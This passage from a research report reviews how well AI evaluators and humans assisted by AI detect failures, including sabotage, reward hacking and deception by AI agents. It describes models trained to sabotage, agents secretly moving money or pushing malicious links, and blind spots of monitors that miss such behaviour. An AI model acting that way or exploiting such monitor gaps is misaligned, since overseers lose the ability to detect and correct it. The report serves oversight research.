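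Earlier results vary just as widely. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three auditing agents. One holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, and Anthropic reports that it uncovered seven of ten behaviours implanted in test models (95% confidence interval about 35% to 93%). Another investigated a model trained to pursue a hidden objective and had a 13% success rate, according to an unofficial summary with the same title as the paper. *AuditBench* reports that three of four human teams had found that objective, but they had auditing tools, so their result is not a value for u.

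### Findings that disappear in the overall report

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a blind test on five models at Anthropic, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They had trained three of the models to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, but not to hide it. Anthropic's internal version of Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts, scored them for various kinds of misbehaviour, and wrote an overall report on each model. The reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

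The summaries and scores of individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage correctly. But all five models also misbehaved in various other ways, more than Anthropic's released models do, and the few decisive transcripts got lost among thousands. A researcher who read some of the highest-scoring transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours. Treutlein and colleagues add that the automatic audit would have succeeded on its own if it had compared the models with a released model, whose scores are much lower.

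Coverage was therefore close to 100% for transcripts that showed sabotage, but only a third for the reports a busy decision-maker would read. Sabotage was also a familiar failure with its own score, "Unprompted Sabotage of Anthropic". A new failure has no dedicated score, though it may raise a more general one. The researcher found many of the incriminating transcripts through a score for bizarre behaviour, which suggests that evaluators should keep a category for behaviour that is merely odd.

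### Failures that consist in something missing

Some failures leave nothing in the text to flag. For example, an agent may skip a safety check or replace a calculator's result without mentioning it. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested something similar by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing a statement and others by deleting one. Eleven AI set-ups reviewed the papers. The best, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all eleven combined caught 93.

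All seven errors that every system missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements that the study was preregistered (its plan was recorded beforehand) and that the paper reported every measure. Without these statements, a reader cannot rule out that the researchers picked the results they liked, but no system raised the issue. The seven misses show that some deletions are very hard to spot, but Litvak gives no separate detection rate for deletions, so it is unclear how hard they are to spot in general.

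The 71% depends on how Litvak chose the errors. The first set was so easy that the models soon found them all, so Litvak made subtler ones, largely by deleting text. The test is therefore better evidence of which errors models miss than of the share they would catch in ordinary papers. Litvak also used a language model to match criticisms to the planted errors, and checked only a few of the results.

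Still, most of these systems did better than the medical reviewers in the previous section, who found about three in ten of the major errors planted in their papers. This comparison is rough because the papers and errors were different. When AI and human reviewers read the same papers, the results were close. Kim and colleagues found that a single AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points made by a human reviewer, while another human raised 25.8%. The AI reviewers did this with fewer attempts, since they were limited to five points per paper and the human reviews averaged 8.8.

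A test on climate-policy studies appears to confirm that AI evaluators overlook omissions. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, built a system called ARGUS to check studies that compare places with and without a policy, before and after its introduction. ARGUS checks each study against 11 requirements, including that the places were following similar trends beforehand. For each requirement, it searches the study for passages, uses a language model to select the relevant ones, and requests a judgement only if any remain.

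Zhang and colleagues planted 11 flaws, one at a time, in a short synthetic study. ARGUS caught eight, including every flaw in which the text described a badly designed procedure. The other three flaws were made by deleting evidence from the study. ARGUS missed them because its search step found nothing relevant, so it recorded "unknown" without asking the model for a judgement. When the same model received the whole study and a separate question about each requirement, it caught all 11 flaws and raised no false alarms.

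The two studies are consistent if omissions are hard to detect because the evaluator has to think of the missing item. A checklist names the item, such as a particular test, so the evaluator only has to look for it in the study. Without a checklist, the evaluator has to know what a sound study or transcript would have contained. Nobody has written a checklist for a new kind of failure, so c is probably lowest for new failures that consist of something missing.

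An "unknown" can still be useful if an expert then checks it. But on 26 real economics papers, ARGUS returned "unknown" for about 40% of the assessments, leaving more than 100 for someone to check.

### Unfamiliar material and shared blind spots

Error rates measured on one kind of material may not hold on another. ARGUS raised no false alarms on the clean synthetic study. Zhang and colleagues then tested it on five real papers, using labels that two annotators had agreed on, and it assigned a higher risk than the labels in 25 of the 33 assessments it completed. Five papers is a small sample, and a rating one level too high is a milder error than a false alarm. But someone who had validated ARGUS only on the synthetic study would not have expected it to overrate risk so often.

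AI evaluators have similar trouble in specialised fields. The scientists who rated reviews for Kim and colleagues identified 16 recurring weaknesses of AI reviewers that human reviewers did not share. Three accounted for most of the incorrect criticisms: a limited grasp of a subfield's methodological conventions, losing track of content across long papers and supplementary files, and exaggerating minor issues. These weaknesses mainly cause false alarms. An evaluator that doesn't know what is normal in a field could also overlook a departure from it, but counting incorrect criticisms doesn't measure how often that happens.

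AI evaluators, like experts on a panel, may miss the same failures. All eleven systems in Litvak's test missed the same seven of 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently, each at its own rate, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. Some of the systems were versions of the same model, and some errors are presumably hard for any reader, so shared training may not explain all of the overlap. An auditor who multiplied the miss rates together would greatly underestimate the chance of every system missing an error.

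Pooling raised detection from 71 to 93, but the eleven systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, compared with 512 from the best system alone. Many of the comments overlap, and Litvak did not measure how many were mistaken. Pooling a few well-chosen systems provides most of the gain, while running the same model three times found no additional errors.

Agreement among AI reviewers supports the same conclusion. Kim and colleagues measured a 21.0% overlap between the points raised by different AI reviewers, compared with 3.1% between human reviewers, and conclude that a panel of AI reviewers would likely reduce the diversity of perspectives. The AI reviewers were limited to five points each, which may have exaggerated the difference by pushing them all towards the most conspicuous problems. Overlap in what reviewers report is also only indirect evidence of overlap in what they miss. Neither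 study measured how often another AI evaluator catches a new failure that the existing one missed, which one would want to know for an audit.

### Coverage for a new failure

These tests differ in how much the evaluator, or the people who built it, knew about the failure beforehand.

| Test | Detection by AI alone | What the evaluator had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| METR, reward hacking | 87% at 5% false alarms | The prompt described the behaviour |
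| Hall and Thompson, reward hacking | Nearly all at 5% false alarms | The same, and transcripts that may have been in its training data |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 of 11, or 11 of 11 with the full text | The checklist had one item for each flaw |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 1 of 3 in the overall reports | One of the scores named the behaviour |
| Litvak | 30% to 71% | The individual errors were new, but their kinds came from existing checklists |
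| *AuditBench* | 22% on the hardest models, 58% with the best tool | The prompt said that a hidden behaviour existed, but not which |

None of these studies shows that a kind of failure was absent from an evaluator's training data. Litvak created the errors for the test, so the models could not have read about them, but missing preregistration statements are a well-known problem. *AuditBench* kept the behaviours out of the investigator's prompt, but a language model has surely read about flattery and invented citations. Its researchers also tuned the tools on models with six of the 14 behaviours. The evidence on new kinds of failure is therefore indirect, and mistaking pep for sycophancy is perhaps the nearest example.

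For planning, 0.8 to 0.95 is a reasonable range for c when the prompt describes the failure and the evidence is in the transcript. For a failure that nobody has described, the *AuditBench* results suggest 0.2 to 0.6, with 0.35 as a working value. That estimate would probably be higher with a more capable investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, and lower if the investigator had not been told that something was hidden or could not make ten guesses without penalty. For new failures that are omissions, c could be well below 0.2.

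If assisted experts keep 90% of the AI evaluator's correct flags and find 10% of the failures it misses, as assumed earlier, their detection rate is 0.38 when c is 0.35, compared with 0.25 for an unaided expert. When c is 0.05, the assisted rate falls to 0.14, and most of the detected failures are ones the expert finds without the AI evaluator's help.

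## Experiments that compare people with and without AI help

The detection rate of 0.38 for assisted experts depends on assumed values of retention (k) and residual detection (r). Experiments can test these values by showing an AI's findings to some people and withholding them from others. Early experiments reported large gains from AI help. Later experiments separated the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong, and its help did little good, or even did harm, on the cases it got wrong.

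### Help with finding flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked paid labellers at OpenAI to list every flaw they could think of in short summaries of longer texts. A language model wrote one of the three summaries for each question about a text. A person wrote the other two, one honestly and one with a deliberate flaw that would be hard to spot. One labeller criticised each summary without help, while another could also see eight criticisms from a language model and adopt any of them with a click.

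Labellers with AI help produced about 50% more criticisms. They found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without, each with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Some of the extra criticisms could have been wrong, so Saunders and colleagues asked the people who had planted the flaws to check them all. These checkers judged 71% of the criticisms written with help to be valid, compared with 73% of those written without it, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest. The 27% is close to the working value of 0.25 for u, although these labellers were not experts and the texts were only a few pages long.

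The model's help may have replaced some of the labellers' own searching. Aided labellers adopted about as many of the model's criticisms as unaided labellers wrote in total, but their total was only about 50% higher, so they must have written roughly half as many of their own as unaided labellers did. This doesn't prove they searched less, because they might have found some of the adopted flaws anyway.

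Saunders and colleagues had trained the AI on criticisms of the same kind of summary, written by the same pool of labellers, so the flaws were similar to those in its training data. The only shift they mention is that the texts were longer than those in training, and they noticed no loss of quality.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied a harder task, reviewing code that ChatGPT had written. Their AI evaluator, CriticGPT, was a model from the GPT-4 family trained further to point out problems. The human reviewers were contractors who reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. Other contractors then rated the reviews without knowing whether a person, an AI or the two together had written them.

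McAleese and colleagues used both planted and natural bugs, and how they chose them affects the comparison. The contractors who planted bugs had to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this. That made the planted bugs harder for AI. The natural bugs came from answers in which a human reviewer had earlier noticed a clear problem, which made them easier for people.

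CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. On natural bugs, raters preferred the AI reviews to the human ones in 63% of cases. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' results mostly to their shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with code libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They add that some people could surely outperform these models. These results therefore apply to typical paid reviewers and may underestimate how well a specialist auditor would do.

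Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. The assisted reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer false or trivial complaints. The assisted contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own. They therefore mainly filtered its comments and seem to have found few serious bugs that it had missed, which suggests that r is low.

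McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT on material unlike its special training, using ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT raised a problem, a second reviewer read the answer with the criticism, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second reviewers who worked without criticisms rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly.

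The two percentages have different denominators, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. If it criticised one answer in ten, the procedure would find serious problems in 2.4% of all the answers. It would have to criticise a quarter of them to match the 6%. The test shows that an AI evaluator can find real problems in material outside its special training. However, GPT-4 had surely read plenty of ordinary text before that training, so the text and its errors may not have been new to it.

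### When the AI is wrong

The overall detection rate can rise even as people catch fewer of the failures that the AI misses, as the detection identity shows. Rishub Jain has led a series of studies to look for this loss. The studies test complementarity, the idea that people and AI systems make different mistakes, so combining them could work better than using either alone.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that a combination of people and AI was more accurate at fact-checking than either alone. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked for the same gain across a wider range of tasks. They report that in the fact-checking study, people alone were right 80.6% of the time, the AI alone 87.7%, and a combination of the two 89.3%. Just showing people the AI's output was often ineffective. Shi,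 Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, report that raters relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw search results and other evidence without its verdict. An audit could similarly show experts suspicious passages without scores, although the AI evaluator would still choose the passages.

Xu and colleagues assembled 1,886 items on knowledge, factual accuracy, reading long texts and detecting deception. More than 420 lay participants answered them through Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Xu and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answer each item 20 times and used its most common answer. On the 952 items in the main test, the majority answer of three people was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 68.9% for GPT-5-mini.

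The best way of choosing between the two answers reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points, or about four items, which is compatible with no gain at all. Even a perfect choice would have gained only about nine points, because people got few items right that the AI got wrong. Xu and colleagues estimate their statistical power at 5.4%, so a study like theirs would detect a true gain of 0.4 points only about one time in 20.

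Xu and colleagues then tested whether AI help improved people's own answers. They used only questions on which the AI had low confidence, since human help should matter most there. Some participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Others saw the question divided into subtasks, with the AI's proposed answers, and filled in the ones on which the AI had low confidence.

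Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 items the AI got right, and by 5.3 points on the 76 it got wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. People adopted one of the AI's suggestions 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

Shi and colleagues repeated the comparison on 3,957 items more closely related to AI safety, such as spotting unsafe plans and lies by AI systems. The 416 raters again came from Prolific, and three of them judged each item in each condition. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, in random order and without Sonnet's confidence in each, to discourage them from accepting the first. In another, Google's Gemini divided the task into subtasks and filled in the answers it was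 confident about.

| People's accuracy, without help → with help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, two likeliest answers | 43.5% → 60.9% | 19.3% → 24.6% |
| Xu and colleagues, subtasks | 43.5% → 35.8% | 19.3% → 20.5% |
| Shi and colleagues, up to three answers | 76% → 84% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Shi and colleagues, subtasks | 78% → 89% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

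The whole-number percentages follow from the overall results that Shi and colleagues report. The rows for Xu and colleagues show individual answers, and the other rows show the most common answer among three raters.

In the study by Xu and colleagues, AI help caused no detectable drop in people's accuracy on items the AI got wrong, but in the study by Shi and colleagues, accuracy on such items fell by about 15 points. One likely reason is that Xu and colleagues used items on which the AI was unsure. People working alone answered only 19% of the items it got wrong correctly, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Shi and colleagues included items on which the AI was confident, and people working alone were right on over a third of those it got wrong. The same would apply to new failures, where an AI evaluator that misses a problem does the most harm if experts would otherwise have recognised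 it.

However, the drop of about 15 points is not a reliable estimate of how much harm the AI help did. Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational and do not claim that the help caused the difference. They also classified items using a separate answer from each model, which may have differed from what the raters saw. On two of the datasets, the separate answers drew on web search, but the assistance did not.

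One dataset comes closer to an audit because raters had to recognise unsafe plans by AI agents. They correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% when they saw candidate answers, and 84.9% with subtasks. Their accuracy on safe plans rose with AI help. The help may therefore have made them less inclined to flag plans as unsafe in general, which would lower both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

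### Why confidence did not show where people were needed

If people can correct some of the AI's mistakes, the AI could handle the cases it is confident about and send the rest to people. This only works if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means that confidence separates correct from wrong answers perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance.

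The best measure of confidence scored 0.81 on a mixed set of 191 items, but every measure scored about 0.5 on the 306 items about deception. The main problem was SHADE-Arena, a set of transcripts in which an AI agent does an ordinary job and sometimes also pursues a harmful secret task. GPT-5-mini gave confident but wrong answers on about 40% of these transcripts.

Rescaling the confidence scores can't solve this. It can turn a claimed 90% into a more realistic 60%, but it does this to right and wrong answers alike, so a person still can't tell which ones to check. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures, adjustments and pairings of people with AI. Even when they picked the best selection rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average result was 0.3 points worse than using the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate.

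This is a reason not to rely on the AI evaluator to flag new kinds of failure for human review. An evaluator that has no category for a failure may confidently pass the transcript, and no person would then see it. If people reviewed a random sample of the transcripts it passed, they would have at least a chance of seeing such failures.

People helped detect deception, although their results were uneven. In transcripts of an AI tutor with a hidden agenda, they were right 83.3% of the time and the AI 81.7%. People caught attempts at social manipulation, such as steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the AI caught technical threats, such as suspicious links disguised as teaching material.

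On SHADE-Arena, people judged 42.2% of transcripts correctly and the AI judged 57.8% correctly. About two thirds of the transcripts contained successful sabotage, so someone who called every transcript suspicious would have been more accurate than either. People probably missed more than half of the sabotage, because to catch half they would also have had to wrongly suspect about three quarters of the other transcripts. Some of the errors may come from the labels. Xu and colleagues counted a transcript as harmless if the secret task had not succeeded, so a person who noticed a failed attempt would have been marked wrong.

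People also complement an AI evaluator better than another AI does. Shi and colleagues measured the association between two sources' mistakes, from 0 (none) to 1 (both fail on exactly the same items). It was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. This agrees with the earlier evidence that AI reviewers miss some of the same problems, and it supports adding people before adding more models.

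### How dividing up the work can remove the question

In the study by Xu and colleagues, dividing questions into subtasks raised accuracy on a set of search questions from 45% to 55%, because participants could look up each fact separately. However, the approach produced wrong answers on all 17 deception items in the test, nine of which the majority of unaided participants had answered correctly.

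The AI had divided the subject of each conversation into subtasks and left out the question of whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one transcript, a tutor tried to make the user click on a malicious link, but GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks about gardening. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, but the 14 subtasks covered matters such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and the AI confidently answered them all itself.

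Seventeen items are too few to estimate a failure rate reliably, and a better prompt might have fixed the problem. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the AI to create subtasks about the assistant's behaviour, which works if the designer already knows that the concern is deception. But when an AI evaluator divides an audit into questions, it may leave out the only one that would have revealed a new failure, and the experts answering the others would have no sign that it was missing.

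### Whether people check the AI or defer to it

A person and an AI working together may outperform either alone even if the person isn't checking the AI's work. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than the model or unaided people did. The researchers suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model helped.

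Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the conversations and suggested a simpler possible explanation, that people often answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the others. In 399 attempts at factual exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. They did best when they sent none. Hard questions could also produce this pattern, by leading to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the pattern doesn't establish how much checking took place.

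Deferring to an AI can look like successful oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and accepts the AI's answers to the rest, of which 60% are right. Together they get 72% right (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60), although the person hasn't caught any mistakes by examining the AI's reasoning. Any gain over the AI alone comes from what the person already knew.

Detecting a new failure then depends largely on whether the expert knows something relevant, as an engineer might about the silently replaced calculator result. If the failure is unfamiliar to both the expert and the AI evaluator, an expert who defers when unsure would assume nothing is wrong because the evaluator flagged nothing. Their success on familiar failures could therefore overstate how well they would do together on new ones.

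Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people recruited through Prolific answered difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. Those who could only chat with it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the AI alone (75%). A second group also saw AI-written arguments for both answers and was right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the AI alone.

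The second experiment gave people much more time to check. Each of the 106 participants, all freelancers in the United Kingdom, received 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave a first estimate, saw an answer from GPT-4, and spent about 20 minutes researching online. The researchers told them the AI's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of the participants also received questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

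Participants were right 73% of the time with the guidance and 74% without it. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done at least as well by accepting all of them and skipping about 16 hours of research each. Specialists who reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer.

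The research also made participants more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less in those cases. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. One of them had looked into all the suggested questions and concluded that the answer must be correct.

Finding no contradiction is even weaker evidence when a failure is new. An auditor checking an AI evaluator's verdict of "no problem" might search for known failures that resemble what the system did. If nobody has described this kind of failure before, the auditor will find nothing and may become more confident in a wrong verdict. Testing the system directly, for example by changing an input and running it again, avoids this problem because it doesn't require anyone to have seen the failure before.

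These experiments do not show that people would have done better without the AI. All participants saw AI output, and the freelancers' first estimates were only slightly better than even odds. GPT-4 helped them greatly overall, but they could not tell when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues point out that experts, who could judge the answers more easily, might show less bias.

### Finding failures and judging given cases

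The early and later results differ partly because the tasks left different amounts of room for improvement. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, people had to find the flaws themselves, and unaided labellers missed nearly three quarters of the planted ones, so an AI could help a great deal by pointing them out. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people mostly had to answer a question about a given item. Without help, they were already right about 76% of the time on items the AI got right, so its help could add little there.

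A review cited by Recchia and colleagues found a similar pattern. Across 106 experiments, teams of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). The teams lost accuracy when making decisions but gained when creating content, which is arguably closer to writing a list of flaws. They tended to beat both people alone and the AI alone when people were better than the AI at the task. Experts who are better than an AI evaluator at recognising new failures might therefore still benefit from its help.

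Under the detection identity, the results of Shi and colleagues, taken at face value, imply that candidate answers help only if the AI is right on more than 69% of items, and subtasks only if it is right on more than 56%. At the coverage of 0.35 estimated for failures that nobody has described, candidate answers would lower accuracy by about eight points and subtasks by about five. This calculation applies their results to an AI that is wrong much more often than the ones they tested.

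An audit leaves more room for improvement, because experts find only about a quarter of the failures unaided. Suppose that unaided experts would find 30% of the failures the AI evaluator flags and 20% of those it misses. Suppose also that, with its help, they keep 85% of its correct flags, roughly as in the study by Shi and colleagues, and that their chance of finding the missed failures falls to 12%, a proportional loss similar to that study's. If the evaluator flags 35% of all failures, assisted experts would find 38% of them and unaided experts 24%. Assisted experts would find fewer failures than unaided ones only if the evaluator flagged less than about 13%.

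That threshold depends heavily on how good experts are at finding what the AI evaluator misses. If they would find 50% of those failures without AI help and lose the same proportion of them with AI help, the help would do harm at any coverage below about 27%. An independent audit is most valuable in this case, and testing for it requires experts, as well as failures that are new to the AI.

| Study | People | Failures | Material new to the AI? |
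|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Paid labellers | Planted flaws and natural ones in summaries | Only longer texts than in training |
| McAleese and colleagues | Contractors with a median of five years of Python | Planted and natural bugs in code | In a side test, mostly on answers without code |
| Xu and colleagues | Lay participants | Natural AI mistakes, and deception by AI systems under instruction | Not measured |
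| Shi and colleagues | Prolific raters | AI mistakes on safety-related questions, including about deception | Not measured for the AI's answers; two datasets were new to the rules for choosing between answers |
| Recchia and colleagues | Prolific participants and freelancers | Natural AI mistakes on specialised questions | Not measured |

The lay participants limit what these studies can show about independent audit, and Xu and colleagues warn that experts could give very different results. Participants in their unaided group could still use other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on them exclusively. The contractors who reviewed code are the closest to professional auditors, but McAleese and colleagues compared them with teams only on code, which is what they had trained CriticGPT on.

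## What people do when the AI evaluator misses the failure

When an AI evaluator flags few of the new failures, assisted detection depends mostly on residual detection (r), the chance that an assisted expert finds a failure the evaluator missed. Over-reliance lowers detection of these missed failures by u₀ − r, where u₀ is the share of them that people find without seeing the AI's output. A low r is therefore not evidence of over-reliance unless u₀ is higher.

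Measuring the harm from over-reliance requires comparing assisted people with unaided people on the failures the AI evaluator missed. If assisted people find 12% of those failures and unaided people find 20%, over-reliance lowers detection by 8 percentage points. If assisted people also find 85% of the failures the evaluator flagged, the 73-point gap between their two results doesn't measure that harm.

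An expert can reasonably spend less time on transcripts that an AI evaluator hasn't flagged if the evaluator catches most failures. Suppose 1% of transcripts contain a failure and the evaluator wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. If it catches 80% of the failures, an unflagged transcript has only a 0.2% chance of containing one. If it catches 20%, as may happen with a new kind of failure, the chance is 0.84%, close to the original 1%. The evaluator's empty list of findings looks the same in both cases, so the expert can't tell from it which one applies.

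### Cancers that the aid did not mark

Breast screening provides some of the most direct evidence on r, because biopsies and later screening show which X-rays contained a cancer. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 60 cases to 20 practitioners who worked in breast screening. Thirty of the cases had cancer. The computer aid had marked the cancer correctly in ten of these, and in the other 20 it had marked nothing or only the wrong areas. On average, the practitioners called back 52% of the patients with cancer for further tests, and they did particularly badly on the cancers the aid had missed.

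To check whether the figure was low only because these cancers were hard to see, Alberdi and colleagues gave the same X-rays to 19 other practitioners without the aid's output. These readers found significantly more of the cancers, and the difference was largest for the ones the aid had missed, so r was lower than u₀. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study after seeing the results of the first. However, the group with the aid included 12 radiologists and the other group only six, so any effect of this imbalance should have favoured the group with the aid.

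All 20 readers with the aid had used it in an earlier trial, where it missed about 30% of cancers. Alberdi and colleagues raised the miss rate to two thirds and chose the other cases so that readers would not notice the change. An auditor would be in a similar position if an AI evaluator had done well on known failures and then encountered new ones. But the aid's developers had trained it on the collection these cancers came from, so the cancers were not new to it.

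In the earlier trial, the aid made no net difference to detection. AuntMinnieEurope, a radiology news site, reports that a later analysis of the same trial found both gains and losses, depending on the reader's sensitivity and the difficulty of the case. An average effect of zero can therefore hide a loss on the cases an audit is meant to catch.

A pilot study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 tested a current commercial AI tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. For the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

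Eye tracking showed that the readers looked at these cancer cases slightly less closely when they had AI, with 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47. This change is small compared with the drop of 32 percentage points, so the readers may have seen some of the cancers and dismissed them. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* supports this possibility. In one of its laboratory experiments, people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless mass when the aid had marked the wrong place.

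The pilot probably overstates the harm from over-reliance, because the readers may have become more reluctant to report anything. On cancer-free cases that the AI had wrongly flagged, they correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. All the readers also worked without AI first, so any change in their habits over the six weeks would look like an effect of the tool. With only ten readers and 14 missed cancers, the size of the drop in detection is also uncertain.

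Experience doesn't remove the influence of a wrong suggestion. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists with different levels of experience. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with help from a purported AI, and those at every level gave significantly fewer correct ratings when its suggestion was wrong. Comparing right and wrong suggestions shows that they influence experts, but not how the same experts would have done without any. A wrong rating may also have more influence than silence, because it gives the radiologist a definite answer to agree with.

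### Reviewers who look where the AI has pointed

Reviewing code is closer to auditing an AI system, because the reviewer has to search through text and write down what is wrong. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors. They analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers, who averaged 11 years of programming experience. The developers did a third of the reviews without help, a third starting from a review by ChatGPT, and a third starting from a supposedly automatic review that the researchers had written to include every planted problem.

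ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from these reviews reported a median of 50%, so they added very few planted problems to those ChatGPT had already found. Developers working alone also reported a median of 50%.

The equal totals suggest that ChatGPT helped developers find some problems but led them to miss others. Developers kept 89% of everything ChatGPT raised. When the supplied review contained all the planted problems, they usually kept every one. If they kept between 89% and 100% of the planted problems that ChatGPT found, r is between 0.14 and 0.22 by the detection identity.

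Tufano and colleagues did not report u₀, but it was probably higher than r. For the two to be equal, developers working alone would have had to find at least 89% of the problems that ChatGPT found, although they found only half of the problems overall. If they found 70% of them, u₀ would be about 0.36. These estimates are rough because they combine averages with medians. The experiment was also small, and its results are compatible with ChatGPT's review either halving or doubling the odds that a developer would find a given problem.

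The developers who started from ChatGPT's reviews may have missed so much because they mostly stayed near the lines it had marked. They commented on 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for those working alone. They listed more problems, an average of 11.8 per review compared with 7.7, but the extra ones tended to be minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the additional problems that ChatGPT raised an average of 1.6 and the planted ones 2.2. One bug that ChatGPT missed made a program use base 8 instead of base 16 when converting numbers to hexadecimal. An audit that counted findings without checking their severity would have made the assisted reviews look better than they were.

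Adding more reviewers helps less when they look in the same places. For one program, three developers working alone raised eight problems in places where only one of them had commented. Three who started from ChatGPT's review raised only three. A panel of AI-assisted auditors could lose some of its diversity in the same way, even if its members come from different fields.

### Material that is unfamiliar to the AI

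These studies show what happens when an AI misses something, but not whether people behave differently when the material is new to the AI. Two experiments from 2021 tested this, and their results appear to conflict.

Liu and colleagues used two sets of defendants, training a model on older defendants and testing it on younger ones. They also trained a model to identify people's professions from online biographies, and treated very short biographies as unfamiliar. Each task had 1,296 crowdworkers, who each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. Only some of them saw the model's predictions.

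With one set of defendants, people agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. The other set showed the same pattern in some conditions, but the biographies generally did not. In the set with the clearest result, the difference also appeared among people who never saw a prediction, because their own judgements differed from the model's wrong predictions more often on the younger, unfamiliar defendants. The pattern therefore doesn't by itself show that people are better at noticing an AI's mistakes when the material is unfamiliar to it.

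Measuring over-reliance requires comparing people with and without the AI's predictions on the same unfamiliar cases. In that set of defendants and in the biographies, people who saw the predictions gave the same wrong answers as the AI significantly more often than people who had no help, so over-reliance persisted on unfamiliar material.

AI assistance could still improve people's accuracy overall. On the unfamiliar biographies, the model was right about 77% of the time and people working alone about 68%. Two of the three ways of showing people the model's predictions significantly improved their accuracy. On the unfamiliar defendants, the models were at most two percentage points more accurate than people working alone, and seeing the predictions made no significant difference to people's accuracy.

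*You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) studied how people rely on a model when cases differ from its training data. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) summarises the earlier study's surprising finding that people relied on the model more for these unfamiliar cases, where it performed worse.

Both findings can hold because agreeing with a model is not the same as relying on it. A person may disagree with a wrong prediction because they reached a different answer, without having any view of the model's reliability. Their confidence may also matter. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that people who don't know how well a model performs judge it by whether it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about. If a case is unfamiliar to the model but clear to the person,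 a wrong prediction conflicts with their own answer. If the case is also unclear to the person, there may be no such conflict, and they may accept the prediction.

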